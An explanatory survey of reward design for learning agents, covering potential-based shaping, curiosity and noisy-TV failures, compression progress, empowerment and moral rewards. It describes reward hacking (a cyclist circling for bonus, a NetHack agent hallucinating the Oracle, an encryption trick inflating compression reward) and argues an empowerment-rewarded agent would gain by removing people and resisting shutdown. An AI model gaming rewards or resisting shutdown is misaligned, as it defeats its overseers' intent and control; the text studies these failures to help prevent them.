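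Even a crude internal score may be good enough when a developer uses it to pick the best of five finished models, because the choice is finite. But training a model on that score adjusts the model's probabilities in small steps, which is much closer to the case where only an equivalent reward is safe.

### How much the theorem proves

A hackable reward does not always lead to hacking. A reward counts as hackable if two policies exist that the reward functions rank in opposite order, but training may never reach those policies, and some reversals are harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, yet a policy that did so would make the dishwashing reward count as hackable. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote flawed proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

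The looser definition in *Correlated Proxies*, which compares the optimised policy with a base policy, allows more proxies to count as safe. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct reward functions and proves that the corrected functions can't be hackable under this definition.

Intrinsic rewards that rely on the agent's own predictions have another source of error, because an agent with exactly the right reward function could still misjudge which policy would earn more reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model *exploitable* if it ranks two policies in the opposite order to reality. On any set of policies that contains an open set, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it preserves the true ranking of all the policies or ranks no policy above another.

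The size of these errors has a limit, however. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ measure the largest error in the model's predicted probabilities for any single step. The model and reality can't then both favour opposite policies by more than about

δ / (1 − γ)²

With δ = 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit on the error is 0.1, and the highest possible return is 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit rises to 10 and the highest possible return to 100. The actual errors may be much smaller, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the discount factor approaches 1.

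### Choosing an internal reward by its results

Designers can still compare imperfect internal rewards by what they lead agents to do. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto set out this approach in 2009 as the *optimal reward problem*. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, applied it to agents with limited foresight, senses or models of the world. The problem is to find

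R* = arg max over R of E[ F(h) ], where h is the history of agent G(R) in environment M

R is a candidate internal reward, and G(R) is an agent that acts only to increase it. The history h records everything that happens to the agent, F is the designer's measure of success, and E is the average over possible histories. The designer runs an agent on each candidate, scores the result with F, and keeps the candidate whose agent scored best.

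The obvious choice for R is the designer's measure. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would do no better with any other reward. In their simulations, however, limited agents did much better with a different one.

In one of them, a simulated bird looks for worms on a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. One worm lies at the end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches it, and its planning takes no account of which corridors it has already searched. The designer wants as many worms eaten as possible. The candidate internal rewards have the form

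R = β₁ · (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second term rewards the bird for doing what it has not done recently. The search over β₁ and β₂ gave these results:

| Agent | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (not recent) | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 | about 1,200 |
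| Rewarded by the designer's measure | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Rewarded by the best internal reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 | about 14,900 |
| Remembers which corridors it has searched | none | none | 0.1153 | about 23,100 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms ate far fewer of them than a bird that moved at random, probably because it kept returning to places where it had eaten, although a new worm never appears where the last one was. The best internal reward gave the recency term nearly seven times the weight of eating. This reward led the bird to search the corridors systematically, which partly made up for its lack of memory.

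The benefit depended on how limited the agent was. In another version, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a few steps ahead, while the longest trip took eight. The internal reward helped most at intermediate planning depths. It did not help a bird that could plan all eight steps or one that could not plan at all.

Some internal rewards also worked outside the environment the search chose them for. Sorg and colleagues built one world with a dark room where the agent lost track of its position, and another with a fan that blew it off course. In both, the best rewards strongly penalised entering places that the agent's model predicted badly. In the windy world, the agent got 0.0782 worms per step with the reward chosen for the dark room, 0.0806 with the one chosen for the windy world, and 0.0335 with the designer's measure. The two worlds were small and similar, so this is modest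 evidence that an internal reward can work in more than one environment.

### Who sets the standard

In all of these simulations, the designer chose the internal reward that scored best on the designer's own measure. The recency bonus is intrinsic, but the designer kept it only because it led to more worms. Singh and colleagues apply the same framework to evolution, where reproductive success replaces the designer's measure and determines which rewards animals feel.

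An internal reward chosen in this way uses no external feedback during training, but it still depends on the external measure used to choose it and carries over any flaw in that measure. Suppose a company tries several internal rewards for a writing model and keeps the one whose model gets the highest user ratings. The ratings are not part of the reward during training, but the company has selected for work that users rate highly, which may include flattery.

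The method also needs a measure that the designer can apply many times, which is easy with simulated worms but not with research that nobody can judge.

### Bonuses that cancel

Designers often add an internal bonus to a task reward without searching over alternatives. With the task reward alone, an agent may wander for a long time before it first succeeds, so a bonus for apparent progress can speed up learning. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can easily change what the agent learns to do.

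In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward whenever it was heading towards the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced failures like this to the form of the bonus and proposed one that avoids them. Each state s gets a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the bonus

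F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state of higher potential, and loses when it moves back.

In a lecture on the paper, Klassen (2016) gives a small example without discounting. The cyclist has four positions before the goal. Each move earns a reward of -1, except the last, which earns 100. One way to encourage progress is to add 3 to the reward for every forward move. Another is to give the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and add the change in potential after each move.

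| Bonus | One move forward | One move back | Forward and back again |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 for each forward move | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Difference in potential | +2 | −4 | −2 |

With the fixed bonus, riding forward and back earns 1 every time, so the cyclist always gains by doing it once more before finishing. With potentials, the cyclist loses the 3 it gained going forward when it comes back, so the loop totals −2, as it did with no bonus. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) calculates that discounting limits the total a fixed bonus can earn from such a loop, but that this total can still be large enough to change the best policy.

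The same cancellation happens along any route. If we add up the discounted bonuses over an episode of N steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving

γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as N grows. In a task that ends, designers can remove it by giving every final state a potential of zero. Otherwise, an agent might prefer to fail in a state of high potential. The remaining term depends only on where the agent started, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect how the policies rank. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the task rewards with and without the bonus are equivalent.

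The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* adds that no other kind of additional reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. A bad potential may slow learning, but it does not change which policies are best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to use a potential that is based on a model's reading of images and can be revised during training.

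### What the guarantee leaves out

A potential-based bonus cannot change how a task reward ranks policies, and it cannot rank them without one. On its own, it gives the same total to every policy that starts in the same state, so it is trivial in the sense defined above. It can help an agent learn a standard that comes from elsewhere, but it is not itself a quality standard.

The guarantee also covers only the best policies, not how the agent reaches them. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* studies navigation in a world with lava. With one choice of potential, discounting gives the agent a small bonus at every step, even when it bumps into a wall, and the bonus grows with distance from the goal. Falling into the lava earns the same total bonus as reaching the goal. Lava is never the best choice, because the task reward is higher for reaching the goal, but the paper predicts more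 deaths early in training, when the agent's actions are still close to random.

Practical systems often satisfy the conditions only in part. *TACO* (2026) uses differences in potential to train agents that work with software tools, but it only estimates the potentials and applies the bonus to whole sequences of actions. It therefore describes the theorem as an argument that the approach is sound, not as a guarantee for the whole system. The reward functions that language models write in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) lack the required form. The paper notes that a one-off bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate but may still change which route the agent prefers. A bonus repeated at every step is riskier because it can make the agent put off finishing.

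### Making curiosity bonuses cancel

Curiosity bonuses reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states or for encountering events it failed to predict. The original theorem covers only bonuses that depend on the states before and after a move. A curiosity bonus also depends on what the agent has already seen, so the same move may earn less the tenth time than the first. Curiosity bonuses also usually reward the agent for reaching a new state without subtracting that reward later. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) points out that this is true of two recent bonuses, E3B and NovelD, so either may change which policy is best.

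*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) cites an agent that became "addicted" to a screen of flashing random images because it could never predict the next one. Designers can reduce the weight of the intrinsic reward until such behaviour stops, but this also reduces the reward's benefit and guarantees nothing about the best policy.

Forbes and colleagues instead convert the bonus into a form that cancels. Let Uₜ be the total discounted curiosity reward from step t to the end of the episode. This consists of the reward at step t, written Fₜ, plus the discounted total from the next step on, so

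Fₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁

This is already a difference in potential, with −U as the potential. The only problem is that at the end of the episode, nothing has cancelled the rewards the agent received. *Potential-based intrinsic motivation* corrects this at the last step. Without discounting, an agent that earned curiosity rewards of 2, 1 and 0.5 would lose 3.5 at the end. Its curiosity rewards would then add up to zero over the whole episode, though they could still affect what the agent tried along the way.

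Forbes and colleagues prove that this leaves the best policies unchanged if the curiosity reward does not depend on the agent's future actions. In tests in two small worlds, one with a locked door and one with a cliff, the method kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training. Their longer paper, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), limits the claim about hacking to an agent that has already reached an optimal policy. An agent can still pursue curiosity rewards before it learns about the deduction.

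Waiting until the end of an episode to correct the bonus is awkward when episodes are long, so *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) corrects it during the episode and no longer requires the corrected bonus to be a difference in potential. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this preserved the benefit of curiosity in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are rare. Agents with the earlier corrections did no better there than an agent with no curiosity bonus. The same survey describes work from 2025 that treats the agent's knowledge as part of the state, so that a theory of shaping can cover rewards for learning.

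All these methods take the task reward as the standard and prevent curiosity from changing it. This is useful when the task reward is correct but infrequent, but it does not help designers who wanted an intrinsic reward because the task reward was wrong.

### A combination with unexpected results

*Motif* (2023), by Martin Klissarov and colleagues, reports an early case of a combined reward that went wrong in an unusual way. The researchers used NetHack, a dungeon game that describes events in short text messages. They showed pairs of these messages to a language model, Llama 2 70B, and asked which was better for the player. For example, it chose a message about a staircase and a helmet over one about solid stone, because a staircase suggested progress. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it to reward a separate agent as it played. The agent received no outside judgment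 during play, although its standard came from the language model.

In one task, Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, using both the reward from the messages and a reward for success. The agent learned to eat something that made it hallucinate, which changed how other creatures looked. When one of them looked like the Oracle, the game's check counted the task as complete. Agents trained on either reward alone did not learn this trick. The researchers called the effect "misalignment by composition".

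A behavior can have the highest total reward without scoring highest on either reward alone. Suppose exploring the dungeon earns 10 from the messages and 0 from the task, while searching only for the Oracle earns 0 from the messages and 10 from the task. If hallucinating earns 8 from each, its total of 16 is the highest of the three.

Converting the message reward into a difference in potential would not have ruled out the trick, because the conversion does not change which behavior is best under the task reward. The task reward already gave full credit for a hallucinated Oracle.

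## Rewards for curiosity, compression and keeping options open

Shaping corrections stop a curiosity bonus from changing the best policy, so the task reward remains the standard. Some researchers have instead trained agents on an intrinsic reward alone. The classic intrinsic rewards measure something about the agent's knowledge or its control over its surroundings, but do not measure the quality of its work. They could still serve as quality standards if the things they score highly turned out to be good and continued to score highly.

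### Prediction error

Suppose an agent has a *world model*, a learned function that predicts what will follow each action. The simplest curiosity reward is the size of the model's mistake:

r = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖²

Here f(s, a) is the state the model predicts after action a in state s, and s′ is the state that actually follows. The agent seeks outcomes it cannot predict. As its model learns from them, the prediction error falls and the agent moves on to other outcomes.

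In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari video games. They hid the game score from the agents, and also the signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal what the designers wanted. One version of the agent scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent found 11 levels. Two agents playing Pong against each other learned to keep the ball in play for so long that the game software broke down.

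In the game Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, which vanish when hit. As bricks disappear, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict, so a curious agent keeps hitting bricks and collects points as a by-product. It also learns to stay alive, because losing its last life returns it to a full wall it has seen many times.

Burda and colleagues suggest that the two scores agree because game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next. If so, the agents did well by a standard that the designers had built into the games. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

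Prediction error has a more basic flaw in that it rewards an agent for watching events it can't learn to predict. If a screen shows the result of a fair coin flip at every step, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the best guess is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 whichever way the coin lands. Learning can't reduce this error, so the agent receives a reward of 0.25 per flip for as long as it watches, but nothing for observing what it has learned to predict. Researchers call this the *noisy TV problem*.

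The problem had not appeared in the games, so Burda and colleagues built a nine-room maze to expose it, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the room furthest from the start. An agent with only that reward never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

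A weak learning algorithm, or a camera that shows only part of the scene, can leave an agent with errors that never shrink, even without true randomness.

### Attempts to ignore the television

One early remedy was to predict only the features of a scene that help identify the agent's last action, which excludes static the agent does not control. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this fails once the agent has the TV's remote control, because its own actions then cause the noise.

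Instead of predicting the future, another method, random network distillation, trains one network to copy the output of a second network that never changes. It rewards the agent where the copy is poor. The target is not random, but every new burst of static is an image the first network has not been trained on, so static can still earn a reward. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested this in a maze where the agent carried the television with it and could watch at any time. Watching earned more intrinsic reward than anything else the agent did. The paper's fix, a memory of past surprises, reduced the attraction but did not remove it.

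A more direct approach is to estimate how noisy each event is and subtract that noise from the prediction error. For the coin, an error of 0.25 minus expected noise of 0.25 leaves no reward. However, the agent must first learn how noisy the coin is, which may keep it in front of the screen for a long time.

### Learning progress

The oldest remedy dates from 1991, long before the maze experiment. It came from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had proposed the prediction-error reward a year earlier. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, calls the first version optimistic, because it assumed that a predictor with large errors would improve. The revised reward is the improvement itself:

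r = (error before learning) − (error after learning)

The table compares the coin with a screen that simply alternates between heads and tails. It uses the average error over many flips.

| Screen | Error before | Error after | Prediction-error reward | Learning-progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Alternating, partly learned | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
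| Alternating, fully learned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for error prefers the coin, while one rewarded for progress prefers the pattern and then loses interest in both screens.

The agent's reward depends heavily on how the designer measures improvement. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a fair coin lands heads, and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each result it sees. After one head, the estimate goes from 0.5 to 0.55, and its squared error on that flip falls from 0.25 to about 0.20. A designer who measures progress on that flip alone would give the agent a reward of about 0.05, even though the new estimate is slightly worse for the next flip. The agent could keep collecting such rewards for ever.

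Hou, An and Du (*Beyond Noisy-TVs*, 2025) avoid this by training a second network to predict the previous model's expected error. The reward is that expected error minus the current model's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they prove that the reward is at least proportional to the information the model has gained, and zero when the model has learned nothing.

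They tested the method in a version of Mountain Car, a simple driving task, where one action froze the car and filled the agent's observations with random numbers. Adding the noise reduced the share of situations their agent visited from 76.5% to 67.0%, a relative drop of 12.4%. Six rival methods had relative drops of between 33% and 86%. Without the noise, however, four of the six explored more than theirs, covering 82% to 91%. The results varied widely between the five runs, so this is better evidence that the method resists noise than that it explores best.

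In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) started from a different problem, that learning about one thing can make a model forget another. They wanted to reward improvement over everything the agent had seen so far, but rechecking all of it at every step takes too much computation. They derived a substitute, which is the current error minus the error that would remain after training had finished. A second network, the critic, estimates this remaining error during training. The reward equals raw prediction error if the critic always outputs zero, and one-step progress if it outputs the error after one training step. In a small grid world that mixed learnable events with random ones, the method produced a more accurate world model, and did so faster, than prediction error, visit counts or random network distillation.

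The remaining error depends on the learner as well as on the world. Bhaskara and Wang point out that it includes whatever the model is too small to learn. They regard that as an efficient use of limited capacity, but it is a problem for judging work, because a difficult proof and a page of static would earn the same reward from a model that could learn nothing from either.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) identifies four ingredients that recur in computational accounts of curiosity: a predictor that can learn, updates to that predictor during the interaction, a reward for its improvement, and actions chosen to earn that reward. By this list, rewarding raw prediction error is not quite curiosity, because it doesn't reward improvement. Even if a language model with fixed weights asks many questions, it lacks the updates during the interaction.

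### Compression as a theory of beauty

Schmidhuber argues that this kind of reward explains not only exploration but also science, art, music and jokes. His argument rests on *compression*, which means using regularities in data to rewrite it in fewer bits. For example, someone who knows the law of gravity can record the paths of many falling apples in fewer bits, because they can calculate most of each path from the law.

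Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, rewards an agent whenever its model learns to compress its past better:

r = C(old model, h) − C(new model, h)

The history h is everything the agent has observed and done. C is the number of bits needed to encode the model and every point where h departs from the model's predictions. If a better model reduces C from 800 bits to 700, the reward is 100. The old and new models must be evaluated on the same history, because C could also fall if the history were easier to predict. C includes the length of the model because an agent could otherwise "predict" its past perfectly by memorising it.

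A variant also counts time, and treats one bit saved as equal to halving the time the model takes to run.

Schmidhuber illustrates what the agent would seek out with a world of red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains noise. The agent learns to open the next unopened red box, even though it has never seen inside it, because it has learned something from earlier red boxes.

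He then uses the same quantities to distinguish *beautiful* from *interesting*. For a given observer, the more beautiful of two comparable things is the one with the shorter description. A thing is interesting while its description is still getting shorter. A song someone has just heard ten times may be beautiful but no longer interesting, and a song in an unfamiliar style may be neither, because the listener can't yet find the regularity in it. Schmidhuber suggests that this is why Schoenberg's twelve-tone music has fewer admirers than pop, and why people who have studied its principles tend to like it more.

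On this account, a completely dark room and a screen of white noise are both boring, because the dark room soon has no regularities left to discover and the white noise has none to begin with.

### A standard that expires

Compression progress is, by design, an unstable standard of quality. The agent that got a reward of 100 the first time it read the work gets 0 the second time, because its model now includes the work's regularities. Another agent that already knew the style might get only 20 from its first reading. The reward therefore ranks works for one reader at one moment. Schmidhuber accepts this and says any theory of good art has to include the observer.

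That may suit a critic looking for new music, but most work has to be done well repeatedly. An agent that writes accurate summaries would get no reward for its hundredth one if it had nothing left to learn from writing them. It would get more reward for trying something strange, so training would push it away from the skill at about the time it had mastered it.

A designer could instead reward beauty, measured by how short a description the observer needs. Beauty changes more slowly, but a dark room or a blank page would score highest. Schmidhuber avoids this by comparing only patterns that the observer already classes as comparable, such as two drawings of a face. The measure therefore depends on a separate way of identifying a work as a face.

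Another possibility is to freeze a copy of the reader and restore it before scoring each work, so that a given work would get the same score each time. The score would still measure learnable regularity, so a made-up fact that fitted neatly with the rest of an article could score higher than a true one that fitted less well.

Not all learnable regularity matters to people, either. At a conference in 2009, Schmidhuber proposed gains in compression as a goal for artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, replied that an agent with that goal would do best to build a machine that encrypts something monotonous and then reveals the key. Suppose the machine prints 1,000 bits that look random, followed by a 100-bit key that turns them all into zeros. An agent that already knows the cipher can store the key instead of the stream, which saves about 900 bits. Each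 new stream and key earns it another 900, while the genuine discovery in the earlier example earned 100.

This is reward hacking without wireheading, because the measurement works as designed. The machine resembles the "delusion box" of later theory, which lets an agent choose its own observations. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) credits the general objection to Rayhawk and adds that people often prefer rewards spaced out so they do not tire of them, even if this means slower compression.

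### Testing progress on sealed data

*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) proposes a way to stop an agent from manufacturing progress. ("Goodhart" refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it.) The designer sets aside a fixed collection of test data that the agent never sees. At each step, the reward is the fall in the model's error on this audit:

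rₜ = E(θₜ₋₁) − E(θₜ)

E is the error, and θₜ is the model after step t. The intermediate terms cancel, as they do with potential-based bonuses, so the rewards sum to the first error minus the last. The agent can therefore increase its total reward only by finishing with a better model. The encryption machine would no longer help, because its keys explain nothing in the audit.

"Signed" means that the agent loses reward when it gets worse, just as the simulated cyclist with potentials lost its bonus by riding back. It therefore can't increase its total reward by forgetting and relearning.

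A finite audit can still misestimate a model's error by chance, so the total reward can exceed the true improvement by up to 2Δ, where Δ is the largest gap between a model's error on the audit and its true error. In the paper's experiments, making the audit four times as large slightly more than halved this gap. Secrecy also matters, because when the researchers naively reused the same audit, an attacker who saw only its scores could exploit it. Drawing fresh samples or rounding the scores kept the damage within the limit.

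This gives compression progress the fixed ranking it lacked. Better models of the audit data rank higher, and this order does not change as the agent learns. But the designer now chooses the data, keeps it from the agent and reports a test result, so the score is external feedback. Protecting the reward this way therefore makes it less independent.

It also measures how good a model of the world is, so it can be a quality standard where the work is prediction, but not for grading an essay.

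### Empowerment

Other researchers reward control over the future instead of knowledge. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined *empowerment* as the amount of information an agent can send, through its actions, to the later state of the world:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

A is the agent's action, and S′ is the state that follows. I is the *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much S′ reveals about A. The maximum is over all the probabilities the agent could assign to its actions, and engineers call it the *channel capacity*. When each action has only one possible outcome, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

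A robot on a grid can move in four directions or stay where it is. In the open, it can reach five squares in one step. In a corner, two of its moves run into walls and leave it where it was, so it can reach only three.

| Position | Reachable in one step | Empowerment | Reachable in two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open space | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

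A robot rewarded for increasing its empowerment will leave the corner without being told where to go. Researchers have used the same reward to make a controller balance a pole on a cart, without specifying balancing as a goal. The controller can tip an upright pole either way but has few choices once the pole has fallen.

The screen of coin flips does not attract this robot, because its actions don't affect what the screen shows. But a television remote that reliably selects any of 100 channels would raise the robot's one-step empowerment from 2.32 bits to about 6.7, far more than open space provides. The formula counts the outcomes the robot can choose between, so a change of channel counts as much as a change of room.

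Empowerment also rewards an agent for having options rather than for using them. A blank page can become more different essays than a half-written one, so a writing agent with this reward has a reason not to write. The reward ranks situations by the options they offer, which is useful to an agent that doesn't yet know its task. But it treats finished work as just one of those options and doesn't distinguish good work from bad.

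A more serious objection is that rewarding an agent for its own options rewards it for acquiring power. If a person in the open blocks two of the robot's moves, its empowerment falls from 2.32 bits to 1.58, as it would in a corner, and removing the person would restore the lost 0.74 bits. A robot that someone has switched off can reach only one state, so its empowerment is 0, which gives it a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Alexander Turner and others have argued since 2019 that many ordinary goals would lead a capable agent to seek power as a means, but an agent rewarded for empowerment has power as its goal.

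### Empowering people instead

Christoph Salge and Polani suggested in 2017 that a robot should increase the empowerment of the person it works with. By the same calculation, a robot in the square next to a person leaves that person four reachable squares, or 2 bits. Stepping aside adds a fifth square, which raises the robot's reward by 0.32 bits. This reward gives the robot no incentive to obstruct people, and calculating it doesn't require information about their goals or their opinion of the robot.

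Flattery does not directly increase an empowerment reward, which makes the reward an attractive alternative to ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, found that severe cases of what it calls disempowerment are a small percentage of conversations but probably number in the thousands each day. It suggests that training for short-term satisfaction may be part of the cause. But the study uses "empowerment" more broadly, to include clarity, confidence and the ability to act on one's values, none of which channel capacity measures.

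*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to assistants that complete a programmer's code. The assistant should write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. The method builds training data from code that people have already written, taking the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a total probability above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and the threshold is 0.5. The first three together have a probability of 0.77, and adding the fourth would lower it to 0.46, so the assistant learns to write three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

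Under certain assumptions, this approximates an upper bound on how much control the programmer gives up by letting the assistant write those lines. It also divides the labour unusually clearly. It is a weaker standard for the code itself, because common mistakes can be as predictable as common good practice, and the assistant would complete both.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) raises three problems with using channel capacity for this purpose. Channel capacity measures people's options as if they could use them perfectly, leaves out whether they can reach their goals, and provides no way to combine the options of several people. A panel of 1,000 unlabelled switches, each with a different effect, offers almost 10 bits, but a person who doesn't know what the switches do gains very little. If two people want to use the same narrow corridor, a robot can increase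 one person's options only by reducing the other's, and a simple total would not penalize giving everything to one of them.

The paper's alternative models how people would behave given each goal they might have, including what they know about the AI and expect of one another. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) takes a similar approach, and defines power as a person's ability to bring about whatever conditions they might want. Its agent maximises this only "softly", favouring actions with higher scores without always choosing the highest, as a precaution against pushing an imperfect measure to extremes.

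Each of these repairs makes the reward depend on more information about people. The original formula used only the robot's actions and their effects. The newer ones also require a model of how people make decisions and a way to weigh one person against another, and a designer has to supply both. If the model of people were wrong, the agent would mismeasure their power, and there would be no ratings to expose the error.

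### Surprise and the dark room

A different family of theories turns curiosity round and has agents avoid surprise. The best known is the free-energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which holds that living things act to keep their observations close to what their internal models expect. The surprise of an observation o is

surprise = −log₂ p(o)

where p(o) is the probability the model gave it. An observation that the model considered 90% likely carries 0.15 bits of surprise, and one it considered 10% likely carries 3.3.

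Critics replied that such a creature should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it would ever be surprising, yet real animals do not do this. Friston, the computer scientist Chris Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark discussed the problem in 2012 in the form of a conversation. Friston replied that surprise depends on the animal's model, which includes expectations about the life it leads, such as moving about, meeting others and not going hungry. If an animal expects light 90% of the time and finds only darkness, each look around gives it 3.3 bits of surprise. A creature could be content in the dark room only if it had evolved to expect one.

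The reply answers the objection, but the standard still depends on what the agent expects. An agent that expected darkness would find the dark room ideal and daylight surprising. Evolution supplied animals' expectations, but a machine's would have to come from a designer or training data.

The expectations must also stay fixed as the model learns. A model that updated freely in a dark room would come to expect darkness, and once it gave darkness a probability of 99%, the surprise would be only about 0.01 bits. Friston's animal stays out of the dark because some of its expectations do not change with what it sees. A machine built on this principle could have a stable standard, but only if someone had fixed the right expectations in advance. With the wrong ones, it would reliably produce dull work, and a writing agent that only avoided surprise would choose the most predictable sentence every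 time.

### Creative autonomy

All of these rewards come with a fixed rule, even when their scores change from day to day. In 2010 Kyle Jennings, who works on computational creativity, argued that a creative system needs more than this. His concern was that a program's output might be no more than an extension of its programmer's creativity. A system has *creative autonomy*, in his terms, if it meets three conditions:

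- It can judge its own creations without asking anyone else.
- It changes its standards without anyone directing when or how.
- Neither its judgements nor its changes are purely random.

Every reward in this section except the sealed audit meets the first condition, independence of signal. The second condition, independence of origin, is much harder to meet. A curious agent's preferences change as it learns, but it cannot decide that progress is the wrong goal.

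DeLeNoX, a program that designs spaceships, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each design into a short code, and searches for ships whose codes are far apart. It then retrains the autoencoder on the ships it has found, which changes how it measures the distance between ships in the next round. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) compares this process with compression progress, because the most unusual ships force the largest changes in the network. The program's designers chose difference as the goal and built in the alternation between searching and retraining.

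Jennings argued that a system would develop autonomy by interacting with other creators and critics, whose opinions would give it reasons to reconsider its own. The system would take in a great deal of outside feedback without being bound to follow any of it. This differs from the usual case for intrinsic reward, in which designers shut out feedback so that it can't change the standard.

Autonomy of this kind does not guarantee quality either, because the three conditions cover how a standard changes but not whether the new one is better. A summarising program that began by preferring accurate summaries and came to prefer one-word ones could meet all three, if it made the change by itself and not at random.

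## Moral and social values written into the reward function

The formulas for curiosity, compression and empowerment don't include terms for honesty, fairness or harm. A designer who cares about those can add them to the reward by turning a moral principle into a formula that the agent applies to its own conduct. The agent then needs no rater during training, but its standard of what is good still comes from the designer, who chose it in advance.

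### Between fixed rules and learned preferences

*Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) places methods for building morality into machines on a spectrum. At one end, designers impose hard rules, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Regulators can read such rules and check whether a machine obeys them, but nobody has defined "harm" for every situation a robot might meet. Rules can also conflict. In one of Asimov's stories, a robot stands still because moving either way would bring it closer to breaking a law, which puts its human colleagues in danger.

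At the other end, a machine learns its values from human behaviour or ratings, without anyone stating a principle. It can pick up preferences that people find hard to put into words, but the method needs a great deal of data and offers no guarantees, and the machine may learn to hack the reward.

Tennant and her co-authors favour a middle position, in which a written principle supplies the reward and the agent learns by trial and error how to satisfy it. This makes the principle weaker than a hard rule that forbids an action, because the agent may still take the action if another reward outweighs the penalty.

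### Two moral rewards in a prisoner's dilemma

The same three researchers applied the idea to a language model in work they presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their model repeatedly played the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Defecting always earns a player more points in the current round, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

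They wrote one reward for each of two traditions in moral philosophy. *Deontological* ethics judges an action by whether it breaks a duty, and the duty here is not to defect against someone who has just cooperated:

R_De = −ξ if the agent defects and its opponent cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0

The number ξ is the size of the penalty. *Utilitarian* ethics judges an action by the total welfare it produces, so the second reward adds up both players' points:

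R_Ut = agent's points + opponent's points

The table gives both rewards for each outcome, with ξ = 3. The last column assumes that the opponent cooperated in the previous round.

| Agent's move | Opponent's move | Agent's points | Opponent's points | Utilitarian reward | Deontological reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
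| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 0 | 4 | −3 |
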